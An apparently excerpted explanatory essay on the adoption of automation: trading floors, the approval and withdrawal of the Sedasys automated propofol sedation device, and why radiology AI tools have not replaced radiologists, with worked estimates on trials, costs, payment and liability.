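The London Metal Exchange still has a ring, where dealers sit in a circle and trade each metal in five-minute sessions. The exchange's contracts fall due on many different dates, and producers and manufacturers use the ring's official prices in their supply contracts. In 2021, after the pandemic had shut the ring for most of a year, the exchange proposed closing it permanently. Some members and industrial customers objected, and the ring reopened that September. Its role is smaller because the exchange now sets closing prices electronically.

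The New York Stock Exchange has the best-known trading floor, but computers match almost all of the exchange's trades. People on the floor still oversee the opening and closing auctions, and floor brokers may enter some orders for the closing auction until ten seconds before it starts, later than most customers elsewhere can. The floor also serves as a television set and helps attract companies choosing where to list their shares. During the pandemic, trading continued without the floor for two months in the spring of 2020.

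## Sedasys: automated sedation that was approved and then withdrawn

Sedasys was a machine that let a nurse give propofol, a fast-acting sedative, during colonoscopies and similar examinations without an anesthesiologist in the room. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, first took it to American regulators in 2002, won approval in 2013 and withdrew it in March 2016. Very few hospitals bought the machine during the roughly eighteen months it was on sale.

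### What the machine did

Gastroenterologists use a flexible camera to examine the colon in a colonoscopy, and the esophagus and stomach in an upper endoscopy. Nurses traditionally sedate patients for both procedures, on the doctor's orders, with midazolam and an opioid such as fentanyl. This produces moderate sedation, in which the patient is drowsy but still responds when spoken to. Propofol works faster and wears off sooner, but slightly too much can put the patient under general anesthesia and stop their breathing. Its American label therefore restricts its use to people trained to give general anesthesia.

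The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) explains how this one worked. Sensors tracked the patient's oxygen level, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. The patient also held a handset that regularly asked, by voice and vibration, for a squeeze. A slow squeeze, or none, suggested that the sedation was too deep. The doctor chose a dose rate, and the machine calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight, gave it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate. If the patient became uncomfortable, the nurse could press a button for a small extra dose. For a patient weighing 80 kilograms, at the highest starting rate:

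Continuous dose = 75 micrograms × 80 = 6 milligrams a minute

Extra dose = 0.25 milligrams × 80 = 20 milligrams

The button delivered more than three minutes' worth of propofol in about 16 seconds, so the machine made the nurse wait 90 seconds before using it again. When the patient's readings worsened, the machine responded in stages.

| Oxygen in the blood | What the machine did |
|---|---|
| Below 96% | Raised the oxygen supply from 2 to 8 liters a minute |
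| 92% | Sounded an alarm, paused the propofol, and later resumed at a lower rate |
| 88% | Raised the oxygen supply to 12 liters a minute |
| 85% | Stopped the propofol until a clinician restarted it |

Sedasys also stopped the drug if the patient stopped breathing. It could never raise the dose by itself. *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017) explains that the clinician had to order every increase. Gastroenterologists and anesthesiologists at Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle thought many people had misunderstood this.

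Sedasys also could not manage an airway. A patient who stops breathing may need somebody to lift the chin, push air into the lungs with a mask and bag, or insert a tube. The American Society of Anesthesiologists objected that the device could neither prevent nor manage a loss of consciousness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*. Sedasys therefore always needed a person beside it, and the dispute was about how much training that person should have.

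### The trial of 1,000 patients

Ethicon ran its main trial at eight American centers between March and October 2007. It randomly assigned 496 patients to Sedasys and 504 to the usual midazolam and opioid. There were 721 colonoscopy patients and 279 upper endoscopy patients. In both groups, a nurse with no training in general anesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction, and everyone knew which method each patient received.

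The main measure combined how far and how long a patient's oxygen level fell below 90 percent, counting only falls that lasted more than 15 seconds. A patient who spent 20 seconds at 85 percent would score 5 × 20 = 100. Colonoscopy patients averaged 17.8 with Sedasys and 98.8 with the usual drugs, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Upper endoscopy patients averaged 38.6 and 60.2, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

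Part of this result may come from Sedasys's oxygen supply rather than from better dosing. About a third of colonoscopy patients in each group stopped breathing for more than 30 seconds at least once, but oxygen levels fell significantly in only 5 percent of the Sedasys patients, against 15 percent of the others. Sedasys turned up the oxygen automatically, whereas the trial required only a minimum flow for the comparison group. Patients benefited either way, but hospitals could have achieved some of that benefit by giving more oxygen with the old drugs.

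The other results mostly favored the machine. The FDA counted 34 adverse events with Sedasys and 48 without it, and the only patient who needed ventilation with a mask and bag was in the comparison group. After a colonoscopy, patients recovered in an average of 2.7 minutes with Sedasys and 6.3 minutes with the usual drugs. Doctors rated their satisfaction at 92 out of 100 with Sedasys and 76 with the usual drugs, while patients were about equally satisfied with both.

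Worryingly, 12 Sedasys patients became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 in the other group. Five of the 12 were briefly under general anesthesia, compared with one patient in the other group. If the two methods were equally risky, chance would still produce a gap as wide as 12 to 5 nearly one time in ten, so the trial did not settle whether Sedasys was riskier. It was also too small to give a precise rate for emergencies. Even with none among 496 patients, the true rate could have been as high as 3 ÷ 496, or about one in 165.

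### The refusal and the appeal

Ethicon applied for approval in March 2008, and the FDA gave the application expedited review. On 28 May 2009 a panel of outside experts voted 8 to 2 to approve the device with conditions. They wanted training in airway management, a follow-up study, and one team member who did nothing but manage the sedation. A narrower majority wanted an upper age limit of 70, which the FDA and the company later dropped.

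The FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011) shows that the agency sent a "not approvable" letter on 26 February 2010 and a formal denial on 26 October 2010. FDAnews' *J&J's Persistence With Sedasys Pays Off With Approvable Letter* (2012) implies that the refusal came in October 2009, probably because it attached the month of the denial to the wrong year. According to The Hospitalist, the formal denial followed the letter because Ethicon chose to treat the letter as a denial, which it could appeal to an independent panel, instead of fixing the problems the letter listed. Only one other company in 20 years had appealed directly to the FDA's commissioner, according to FDAnews' *Hamburg Agrees to Hear Appeal of Rejection of Ethicon Device*. European and Canadian regulators approved the machine in May 2010.

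The FDA's device center considered the episodes of deep sedation a "serious safety signal". It also doubted that a short course could prepare nurses for them, because nobody had tested whether the course worked. Ethicon replied that none of the five patients under general anesthesia had stopped breathing or run short of oxygen, and that the trial itself had tested the training.

They also disagreed about the comparison group. The device center wanted a trial against propofol given without the machine by people trained in general anesthesia. Ethicon answered that Sedasys would replace midazolam and opioids, so its trial had used the right comparison. That answer is hard to reconcile with how the company later sold the machine. "There doesn't need to be an anesthesiologist participating anymore," a Sedasys executive said in a 2015 newspaper report, reprinted in the Americus Times-Recorder as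 *Sedation device could replace doctors*. If Sedasys was meant to do without anesthesiologists, the trial should have compared it with them.

According to the FDA, Ethicon withdrew the appeal on 28 November 2011, about two weeks before the panel was due to meet. FDAnews' *Ethicon Drops Sedasys PMA Appeal As FDA Agrees to "Expeditious" Review* (2011) reported that the agency had agreed to look at the application again. The FDA approved Sedasys on 3 May 2013, more than five years after Ethicon had applied.

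When the FDA approved Sedasys in 2013, the clinical evidence was still the 2007 trial. The changes were a training program from an independent medical society and a rule that an anesthesia professional must be close by. Nobody had yet measured how well the training worked in practice, so the FDA could arguably have approved the machine under much the same rule in 2010. Three years of the delay therefore look like a lag in permission, though Ethicon might have refused such a restriction in 2010.

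### How the conditions shrank the saving

The approval covered only part of what Ethicon had hoped to sell:

- Patients had to be adults in the two healthiest classes of the anesthesiologists' scale, which runs from healthy people through those with mild disease to the gravely ill.
- The machine could give only light to moderate sedation, and only for colonoscopy and upper endoscopy.
- The person giving the sedation needed special training and could have no other task during the examination.
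- A professional trained in general anesthesia had to be on site and immediately available to help.

The last condition mattered most. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who chaired the anesthesiologists' committee on Sedasys, told an outpatient surgery magazine (Gapinski, 2016) that the wording left it unclear whether the professional should be in the room, a few minutes away or somewhere in the building. The approval document specifies "on site" but gives no number of minutes.

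A hospital already has anesthesiologists in its operating rooms, so one of them can be on call for the endoscopy unit at little extra cost. A freestanding clinic would have to hire somebody to wait. Suppose, for illustration, that this costs $2,000 a day, that an anesthesiologist would otherwise charge $600 per patient, and that Sedasys costs $150 per patient:

Saving with 20 patients a day = 600 − 150 − (2,000 ÷ 20) = $350 each

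Saving with 5 patients a day = 600 − 150 − (2,000 ÷ 5) = $50 each

The limits on patients had a similar effect, because clinics still needed an anesthesiologist for sicker patients. Carl Noback, a doctor at a company that sells anesthesia services, told Gapinski that everyone having an upper endoscopy has some illness and that many colonoscopy patients fall outside the two permitted classes. But he had a commercial interest in saying so, and Virginia Mason found plenty of eligible patients.

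Ethicon could get the on-site rule lifted by completing two studies. In one, staff would have to respond to every alarm among 866 patients, and a single confirmed failure would keep the rule in place. The other would follow 7,430 patients and allow at most one rescue by an anesthesia professional, provided that poor training had not caused it. If the true rate were one rescue per thousand patients:

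Expected rescues = 7,430 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 7.4

Chance of seeing no more than one ≈ 0.5 percent

Passing would have been strong evidence that rescues were rarer than one in a thousand, but it would have required many patients, and few hospitals owned the machine.

### Who would have kept the difference

News reports compared a fee of $150 to $200 for Sedasys with one of up to $2,000 for an anesthesiologist. The higher figure is the top of a range that starts at about $600, and insurers evidently often paid less than that. The Americus Times-Recorder's article puts spending on anesthesia for colonoscopies at $1.1 billion in 2009. HealthLeaders cites research by the RAND Corporation showing that the share of colonoscopies with anesthesia services rose from about 14 percent in 2003 to more than 30 percent in 2009 and nearly half in 2013. If Americans had about 14 million colonoscopies a year, as PublicSource's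 *Healthcare innovation threatens anesthesiologists* reports:

Colonoscopies with anesthesia services = 30% × 14 million = 4.2 million

Average spending = $1.1 billion ÷ 4.2 million ≈ $260

At $260, Sedasys would have saved about $60 to $110 per patient, before the cost of the professional on call. This is only a rough estimate because the figures come from different sources and years.

The saving also went to the wrong party. An insurer typically paid the clinic and the gastroenterologist a fixed amount for the examination, including equipment and drugs, while an anesthesiologist sent a separate bill. Take an invented payment of $1,000 for the examination:

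With an anesthesiologist: insurer pays 1,000 + 600 = $1,600, clinic keeps $1,000

With Sedasys: insurer pays $1,000, clinic keeps 1,000 − 150 = $850

The insurer saves $600 and the clinic loses $150, but the clinic decides whether to use the machine. A practice that employed its own anesthesia staff would also lose the fees for their work. LIFFE's members stood to lose from automation too, but they eventually faced a rival that was taking their business, and gastroenterology clinics faced no such pressure.

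Some insurers refused to pay for anesthesia during endoscopy, which gave clinics treating their patients a reason to look for something cheaper. Then in 2015 Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, decided to pay for anesthesia at screening colonoscopies, according to Coronis Health (2025), a medical billing firm. The decision came just as Ethicon was trying to find buyers.

The price of the machine is uncertain. *Anesthesiologists Battle Cost-Saving Colonoscopy Sedation Device*, in Becker's ASC Review, says hospitals would pay about $150 per use rather than buy the equipment, whereas Gapinski mentions a purchase price of up to $200,000.

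### What happened in hospitals

Virginia Mason began using Sedasys in September 2014 and within three months was using it for almost all its low-risk outpatient endoscopies. Lin and colleagues compared 2,677 colonoscopies from the first year with 2,286 from the year before, when the same 17 doctors had used midazolam and fentanyl. Doctors completed about 99 percent of the examinations with either method. Sedasys patients left the recovery room after 31 minutes instead of 46, and 83 percent arrived there awake, up from 49 percent.

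Two patients briefly needed help breathing with a mask and bag. For one, the doctor called an anesthesiologist, but the patient recovered before the anesthesiologist had to intervene. No anesthesia professional intervened in any of the 2,677 examinations, so the true rate of intervention was probably below one in 890, close to the FDA's target but short of it. The comparison is limited because there were no complication figures for the earlier patients, the unit did not use the machine on people with serious heart or lung disease, and five of the doctors and nurses who wrote the study had been consultants for Sedasys.

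Faster recovery saved the hospital money too, though apparently not enough to cover the fee. Lin and colleagues report a saving of more than $14,000 a month in overtime. With about 4,000 examinations of all kinds in the year:

Overtime saved per examination = 14,000 × 12 ÷ 4,000 = $42

The fee was $150, so that left the hospital to cover over $100 per patient, unless it used the shorter stays to treat more people.

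Loma Linda University Medical Center in California reached a different conclusion. Michael Volk, its head of gastroenterology, told Gapinski that the hospital first used Sedasys for every eligible colonoscopy patient, then only for people who were hard to sedate by the usual method, because of the cost of the disposable parts and the longer set-up.

### Why it failed

Ethicon said only that it was focusing on products with better growth prospects. A month earlier, Johnson & Johnson had announced about 3,000 job cuts in its medical device business (Gapinski, *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*). The restructuring probably determined the timing of the withdrawal, but it does not explain the poor sales, and the company would have had little reason to drop a machine that was selling well.

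MIT Technology Review's *Automated Anesthesiologist Suffers a Painful Defeat* (2016) blames the withdrawal of Sedasys on poor sales and on resistance from doctors and nurses. Anesthesiologists did fight the device before approval, but their society dropped its opposition once Johnson & Johnson had accepted limits on its use, and it published guidelines for the machine. By the time hospitals could buy Sedasys, the specialty's organized opposition had largely ended. If that opposition had a lasting effect, it was on the conditions of approval. A Sedasys manager called the permitted use "very narrow, which is comforting to anesthesiologists", according to PublicSource. But the trial results also gave the FDA reason for caution, so the society was not solely responsible for the limits.

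Anesthesiologists also blamed the machine's technical limits. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, say it failed because it could only lower the dose, worked too slowly for short upper endoscopies, and gave no more than moderate sedation. Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014), in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation*, had warned before the launch that these examinations often need deep sedation. According to HealthLeaders (2015), many patients and doctors wanted deep sedation, which only an anesthesia professional could provide.

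The evidence from Seattle partly contradicts this. Only 4 of the 2,677 colonoscopy patients there were markedly uncomfortable because of too little sedation, and the staff became enthusiastic about the system. Upper endoscopy was harder there too. The objection about the depth of sedation therefore seems stronger for upper endoscopies than for colonoscopies, and strongest in clinics whose patients were used to being fully unconscious.

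Payment seems the best single explanation. It accounts for Loma Linda's retreat, and Andrew Ross of Virginia Mason told Gapinski that the company had called its decision "driven purely by economics". Lin and colleagues also cite practices' financial incentives to keep using anesthesiologists. They expected sedation without anesthesiologists to spread once insurers paid one price for everything, including anesthesia. Nobody could test that prediction with Sedasys, because it was withdrawn before payment changed.

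Fear of lawsuits may have contributed. William Landess, a nurse anesthetist who ran anesthesia services for a South Carolina hospital group, suspected that facilities did not want the liability, but he gave no example of one that had refused for this reason.

### Sedation after Sedasys

Anesthesiologists already used a different kind of automation, called target-controlled infusion. The doctor chooses a drug concentration, and a pump uses the patient's age, weight and other details to calculate the dose that should produce it. Mahmoud and Mason describe this as routine in many countries in 2018, though not in the United States. Target-controlled infusion helps a trained person give the drug more precisely, while Sedasys was meant to let somebody with less training give it. Researchers have also built closed-loop systems, in which readings from the patient control the dose directly.

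In late 2016, nurses at Virginia Mason began giving propofol with an ordinary programmable hospital pump instead of Sedasys, following the dosing and safety rules that Sedasys had enforced. Lin and colleagues reported excellent results from the first 200 or so patients. Much of what the hospital had gained from Sedasys was apparently a legal way for nurses to give propofol, since American labeling, insurance rules and hospital policies all discouraged them from doing so without it.

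Others have also relied on training instead of a special machine. *The stepwise implementation of a safe and effective Endoscopist-Directed Nurse-Administered Propofol Sedation* (Godambe, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes an Australian program that taught nurses to give propofol under the gastroenterologist's direction, partly through simulated emergencies. The paper compares 118 colonoscopies sedated this way with 118 in which an anesthetist gave the sedation. Even if none of the 118 patients sedated by nurses had an emergency, that would show only that emergencies probably occurred in fewer than one in 39 cases.

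## Radiology AI: many approved tools, few that read alone

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years, or ten at most, AI would interpret X-rays and other scans better than radiologists. Ten years later, the United States has more radiologists than it had then and still cannot fill its vacancies.

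The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, points out that Hinton's remark combined a forecast with a piece of advice. The forecast that machines would take over the diagnosis of images was within Hinton's field. Whether to stop training radiologists also depended on how hospitals, insurers and patients would respond, which was outside his expertise. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports that Hinton later said in an email that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

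The number of practicing American radiologists has grown by about 10 percent in ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 openings, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay in 2025 was $571,000 in one survey, up 9 percent in a year, and $610,000 in another survey, summarized by the radiology software vendor RT Medical. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, which uses more than 250 AI models, has increased its radiology staff by 55 percent since 2016.

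The supply of AI tools grew much faster. RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors* counts 1,164 radiology products among the 1,524 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by the end of March 2026. The agency authorized 331 AI devices in 2025, compared with an average of fewer than two a year from 1995 to 2014, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026). But nearly all of the radiology products assist a radiologist, and most do only a small part of the job, so the number of approvals doesn't show that hospitals are what is holding automation back.

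### One finding at a time

A typical product answers one question about one kind of scan, such as whether a chest CT scan shows lung nodules. A radiologist has to report anything important on any scan, including things nobody asked about, such as a tumor on a scan ordered to look for a blood clot. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, estimates that about 60 percent of the models are for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer, although those conditions account for only a minority of American scans.

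Hospitals can run dozens of tools on the same scan, but the false alarms add up. Suppose a hospital runs 50 tools, and each one wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy patients:

Chance that a healthy patient gets no false alarm = 0.95^50 ≈ 8 percent

Average false alarms per healthy patient = 50 × 0.05 = 2.5

Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News for *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because somebody has to check each result. Andrew Moriarity, a Michigan radiologist who considers himself an AI optimist, made the same complaint to Issue Number One, a publication of the City University of New York's journalism school. About 30 percent of American radiologists used AI routinely in 2025, and a 2024 estimate that Mousa cites found that 48 percent used it at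 all. Some tools do save time. One at the Mayo Clinic instantly measures kidney volume, a task that used to take a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes.

Developers have started to build broader products. In June 2026 Aidoc announced that the FDA had given its software a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale (Aidoc, 2026). The software drafts reports for chest X-rays only, and a clinician still gives final approval.

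Accuracy also tends to fall when a tool moves to a new hospital. Mousa reports drops of up to 20 percentage points, partly because hospitals use different scanners and record their data differently. A tool that found 90 percent of pneumonia cases where it was trained and 70 percent elsewhere would miss 5 of every 50 cases at the first hospital and 15 of every 50 at the second. Developers usually train on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis, so the tools do worse on blurred images and mild disease. One radiologist told Mousa about a tool that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

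FDA clearance provides little reassurance on this point. Among the 2024 products whose makers said how many hospitals had supplied the test data, 38 percent had used only one. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, an article on a radiology news site, reports that 1,376 of the first 1,430 AI devices went through the streamlined 510(k) process, in which a maker compares its product with one already on sale. Researchers at MIT then looked for registered prospective trials of the devices, meaning trials that follow new patients instead of reusing old scans. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, they found such trials for 0.3 percent of the radiology tools. *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a CNN article, gives the number of radiology tools at about that time as 1,041:

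Radiology tools with a registered prospective trial = 0.3 percent × 1,041 ≈ 3

### Computer-aided mammography, 1998 to 2018

Even an imperfect tool ought to help a radiologist if the two make different mistakes. Langlotz gave Knowable Magazine the example of software that finds 95 percent of lung nodules, while radiologists find 90 percent. If their misses were unrelated:

Nodules that both miss = 5 percent × 10 percent = 0.5 percent

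Together they would find 99.5 percent. As with paired autopilots, that figure is wrong if the errors are linked, and radiologists who see the software's answer first may stop looking.

Radiologists used an earlier generation of software, called computer-aided detection, on millions of women. It marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. After trials suggested that it improved accuracy, the FDA approved it for mammography in 1998. In 2001 Medicare began paying $7 extra for each screening mammogram that a radiologist read with it. By 2010 radiologists were using it for about 74 percent of American mammograms.

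The benefit largely disappeared in ordinary clinics. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 screening mammograms from 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors performed 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancers. Other researchers found that a second human reader detected more cancers and slightly reduced the number of women called back for further tests, whereas the software detected no more cancers and increased callbacks by 10 percent.

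A 2004 experiment suggests one cause. Twenty breast-screening specialists read a set of films with the computer's prompts and found about half of the cancers. A separate group read the same films without prompts and found 68 percent. The difference was greatest where the software had missed the cancer, apparently because doctors took the lack of a prompt to mean that the film showed no cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra for computer-aided readings in 2018.

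Computer-aided mammography therefore had the opposite problem from the apartment elevator. The FDA permitted it, Medicare paid for it, and most radiologists used it before anyone had shown that it helped patients. The extra $7 is the most obvious reason it spread so widely despite disappointing results. This history is also a reason not to judge what AI products can do by how many have been cleared.

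### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence for newer software comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published its main result in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). According to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

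The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. If the AI group had been missing more cancers at screening, it should have had more of these later. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without:

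Interval cancers with AI = 1.55 × 53.0 ≈ 82

Interval cancers without AI = 1.76 × 52.9 ≈ 93

Chance alone would make the gap between the groups vary by about √(82 + 93) ≈ 13, so a difference of 11 does not show that AI prevented any cancers. The researchers claimed only that AI-supported screening was no worse, within a margin set in advance. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) highlights a 16 percent lower rate of invasive interval cancers, but that figure deserves even more caution because it rests on fewer cases.

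Other results were clearly favorable. Radiologists with AI found a larger share of cancers than those without it, who found 73.8 percent, and both groups gave the all-clear to 98.5 percent of women without cancer, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Earlier results from the same trial, summarized in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, showed that radiologists with AI detected 29 percent more cancers at screening and had 44 percent less reading to do. The article's headline is misleading, since the AI group had fewer interval cancers.

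The 44 percent makes it possible to estimate how often the software did without a second reader:

Readings per woman = 2 × (1 − 0.44) = 1.12

Share of women with one reader ≈ 88 percent

In the MASAI trial, AI replaced the second radiologist for nearly nine women in ten, but a radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial therefore supports using one radiologist instead of two for most mammograms in countries that use two readers. American screening programs usually have only one, so they could remove a reader only by letting software read alone, which the trial did not test.

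### Sorting out normal chest X-rays

The best candidate for unattended reading is the normal chest X-ray. Chest X-rays make up about 40 percent of diagnostic imaging (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*), and many show nothing wrong. The software scores each X-ray for how likely it is to be abnormal, reports those below a threshold as normal, and passes the rest to a radiologist. With a lower threshold, the software misses fewer abnormalities but leaves more X-rays for the radiologist to read.

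*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of this approach. The counts it collected show how much the results differ.

| Country | X-rays | Abnormal X-rays the AI missed | Normal X-rays it cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,529 | 10 of 1,100 (0.9%) | 120 of 429 (28%) |
| Netherlands | 1,670 | 18 of 225 (8%) | 867 of 1,445 (60%) |
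| United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 749 of 19,632 (4%) | 935,503 of 1,289,811 (73%) |
| India | 1,012,851 | 1,011 of 3,033 (33%) | nearly all |
| Russia | 575,549 | 290 of 260,348 (0.1%) | all 315,201 |

The Danish system missed very little, but in exchange it removed little work:

X-rays taken off the radiologists' list = (120 + 10) ÷ 1,529 ≈ 8.5 percent

The Indian system would not be very attractive to a hospital, because it left radiologists almost nothing to read and missed a third of the abnormal X-rays.

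The Russian study looks much better than the others, and it was the only large one to follow patients in real conditions. Its figures are hard to believe, though. They imply that 45 percent of people in a screening program had an abnormal X-ray, while Vasilev and colleagues put the usual range at 1 to 20 percent. They also imply that the AI did not raise a single false alarm in more than half a million X-rays. The likeliest explanation is that the count treats every X-ray the AI flagged as abnormal. In that case the perfect record on normal X-rays means nothing, and the miss rate is too low. If 5 percent of the X-rays were really abnormal:

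Abnormal X-rays = 5 percent × 575,549 ≈ 28,800

Share missed = 290 ÷ 28,800 ≈ 1 percent

A miss rate of 1 percent would still be good and roughly equal to the Danish result, but it would be ten times the figure in the table. Vasilev led both that study and the review. He and his colleagues conclude that these systems are ready for clinical use and that regulation often holds them back. The evidence supports a more cautious conclusion, because only two of the 11 studies followed new patients as they came in.

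There is also no agreed definition of "normal". Nash and colleagues point out that a normal X-ray looks different in an old person with chronic lung disease than in a healthy young person. Even with a clear X-ray, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss might still need a CT scan, and a radiologist who reads the doctor's request would know that.

Nash and colleagues nevertheless think that British hospitals could use such software before long, with safeguards. They suggest that radiologists could check a random sample of the X-rays the AI has cleared. Such checks would be slow to reveal a problem. Suppose a hospital's AI clears 20,000 X-rays a year and wrongly clears one in every 1,000:

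Wrongly cleared X-rays = 20,000 ÷ 1,000 = 20 a year

Found by checking 5 percent = 5 percent × 20 = 1 a year

One error a year would not tell the hospital whether its software was getting worse.

### Who has to read the scan

The FDA requires more of autonomous software than of assistive software because, with nobody checking its work, a fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. With an assistive tool, a licensed physician must still read the scan and sign the report. The maker of an autonomous tool has to show, among other things, that the software will reject images it cannot handle, such as blurred ones or those from an unfamiliar scanner. Mousa adds that a maker who retrains a model needs new approval, so products on sale tend to lag behind the latest research.

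British law goes further and rules out autonomous reporting, because the regulations on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off every report. Data-protection law also lets people opt out of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, so a hospital would have to run a second process for patients who refused. Many might refuse. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80 percent of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5 percent supported letting it work alone.

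Payment in the United States has much the same effect as the British rule. Medicare and its counterpart for poorer Americans, Medicaid, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital receives $20 for reading an X-ray, that the radiologist's time costs $12, and that an AI reading costs $2:

Radiologist reads: 20 − 12 = $8 gained

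AI reads alone: 0 − 2 = $2 lost

The hospital would lose money by using the cheaper reader. Assistive tools do better under these rules, and some have their own payment codes. *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026), a company announcement, lists Medicare codes for two new tools that analyze chest CT scans. According to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026), the market research firm MedScout found that payment determines which imaging AI spreads widely. It also found that because radiologists are scarce, hospitals buy AI to add capacity rather than to replace staff.

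Liability is another obstacle. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and many insurers now cover only readings that a physician has reviewed. One insurer, Berkley, has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". Gans regards this caution as a response to a real risk, because a flaw in software affects every patient it reads. Suppose a flaw causes one missed cancer per 1,000 scans:

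Radiologist reading 10,000 scans a year = 10 missed cancers

Software reading 5 million scans a year = 5,000 missed cancers

The average patient faces the same risk either way, but the software's insurer could face thousands of claims at once. Nash and colleagues found no settled rule on whether the manufacturer or the hospital would be responsible. Makers of assistive tools usually avoid the question by stating in their instructions that the doctor is responsible for every decision.

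### The systems cleared to act alone

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit got European clearance for ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. According to The Verge's *First autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*, Oxipit planned for each hospital to run the software on its past X-rays, then use it under supervision, and only then let it report alone. Oxipit said ChestLink had made no "clinically relevant" errors in pilot programs, although the company itself decided which errors were relevant. It expected the first hospitals to use the software autonomously by 2023.

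Reliable figures on how many hospitals do so are scarce, but few appear to have adopted full autonomy. HIT Consultant (2026) reported in March that Sectra, a Swedish medical imaging company, had agreed to buy Oxipit, and noted that most radiology AI still works as a "co-pilot". Sectra's product page, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, recommends ChestLink for hospitals that already use its semi-autonomous version and are ready for the next step. If ChestLink was good enough when Europe cleared it, its lag is already at least four years. But independent evidence on its accuracy is limited, so a hospital would have had good reason to wait for more.

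Other companies have obtained clearance they could not fully use. Behold.ai, a British company, said in 2020 that it had clearance for AI that identifies normal chest X-rays, but British regulators required a radiologist to check every result. In January 2025 a public clinic in Singapore began sorting its 300 to 450 chest X-rays a month with AI. According to *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, a study of the program, a family doctor may review X-rays the AI marks as normal and act on them immediately, but a radiologist still reports on all of them by the next day.

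The United States has permitted unattended diagnosis outside radiology. In 2018 the FDA cleared IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes. The clearance covers only adults with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and the software needs two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, both centered on the same part of the retina. If glare or poor focus spoils them, it must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist.

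IDx-DR avoids several of radiology's problems. It only has to detect one disease, and the clinic can take another photograph if the first is poor. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, promises to compensate clinics that follow the FDA's conditions for harm from the software's mistakes. That promise removes much of the liability problem without any change in the law. A company seems less likely to make the same promise for software that looks for any disease on any scan.

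### Why faster reading has not reduced the number of radiologists

Even a machine that read every scan perfectly would do only part of a radiologist's work. Radiologists also supervise scans, advise other doctors, teach, and check whether a requested scan is the right one. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. If AI reduced that time to zero and the number of scans stayed the same:

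Radiologists needed = 1 − 0.36 = 64 percent of the present number

Growth in scans that would restore the old number = 1 ÷ 0.64 − 1 ≈ 56 percent

American radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. At that rate, growth would cancel the entire saving in about 14 years, and AI has saved far less so far.

The 36 percent figure is old and does not describe everyone. Some radiologists work from home and read scans all day. Jeff Chang, who co-founded the AI company Rad AI, spent ten years reading 150 to 200 scans on each night shift in an emergency department. For a radiologist who spends 80 percent of the day reading, perfect AI would cut the work to a fifth, and the number of scans would have to grow fivefold to make up for it. Averages could therefore hide a serious threat to jobs that consist mostly of reading.

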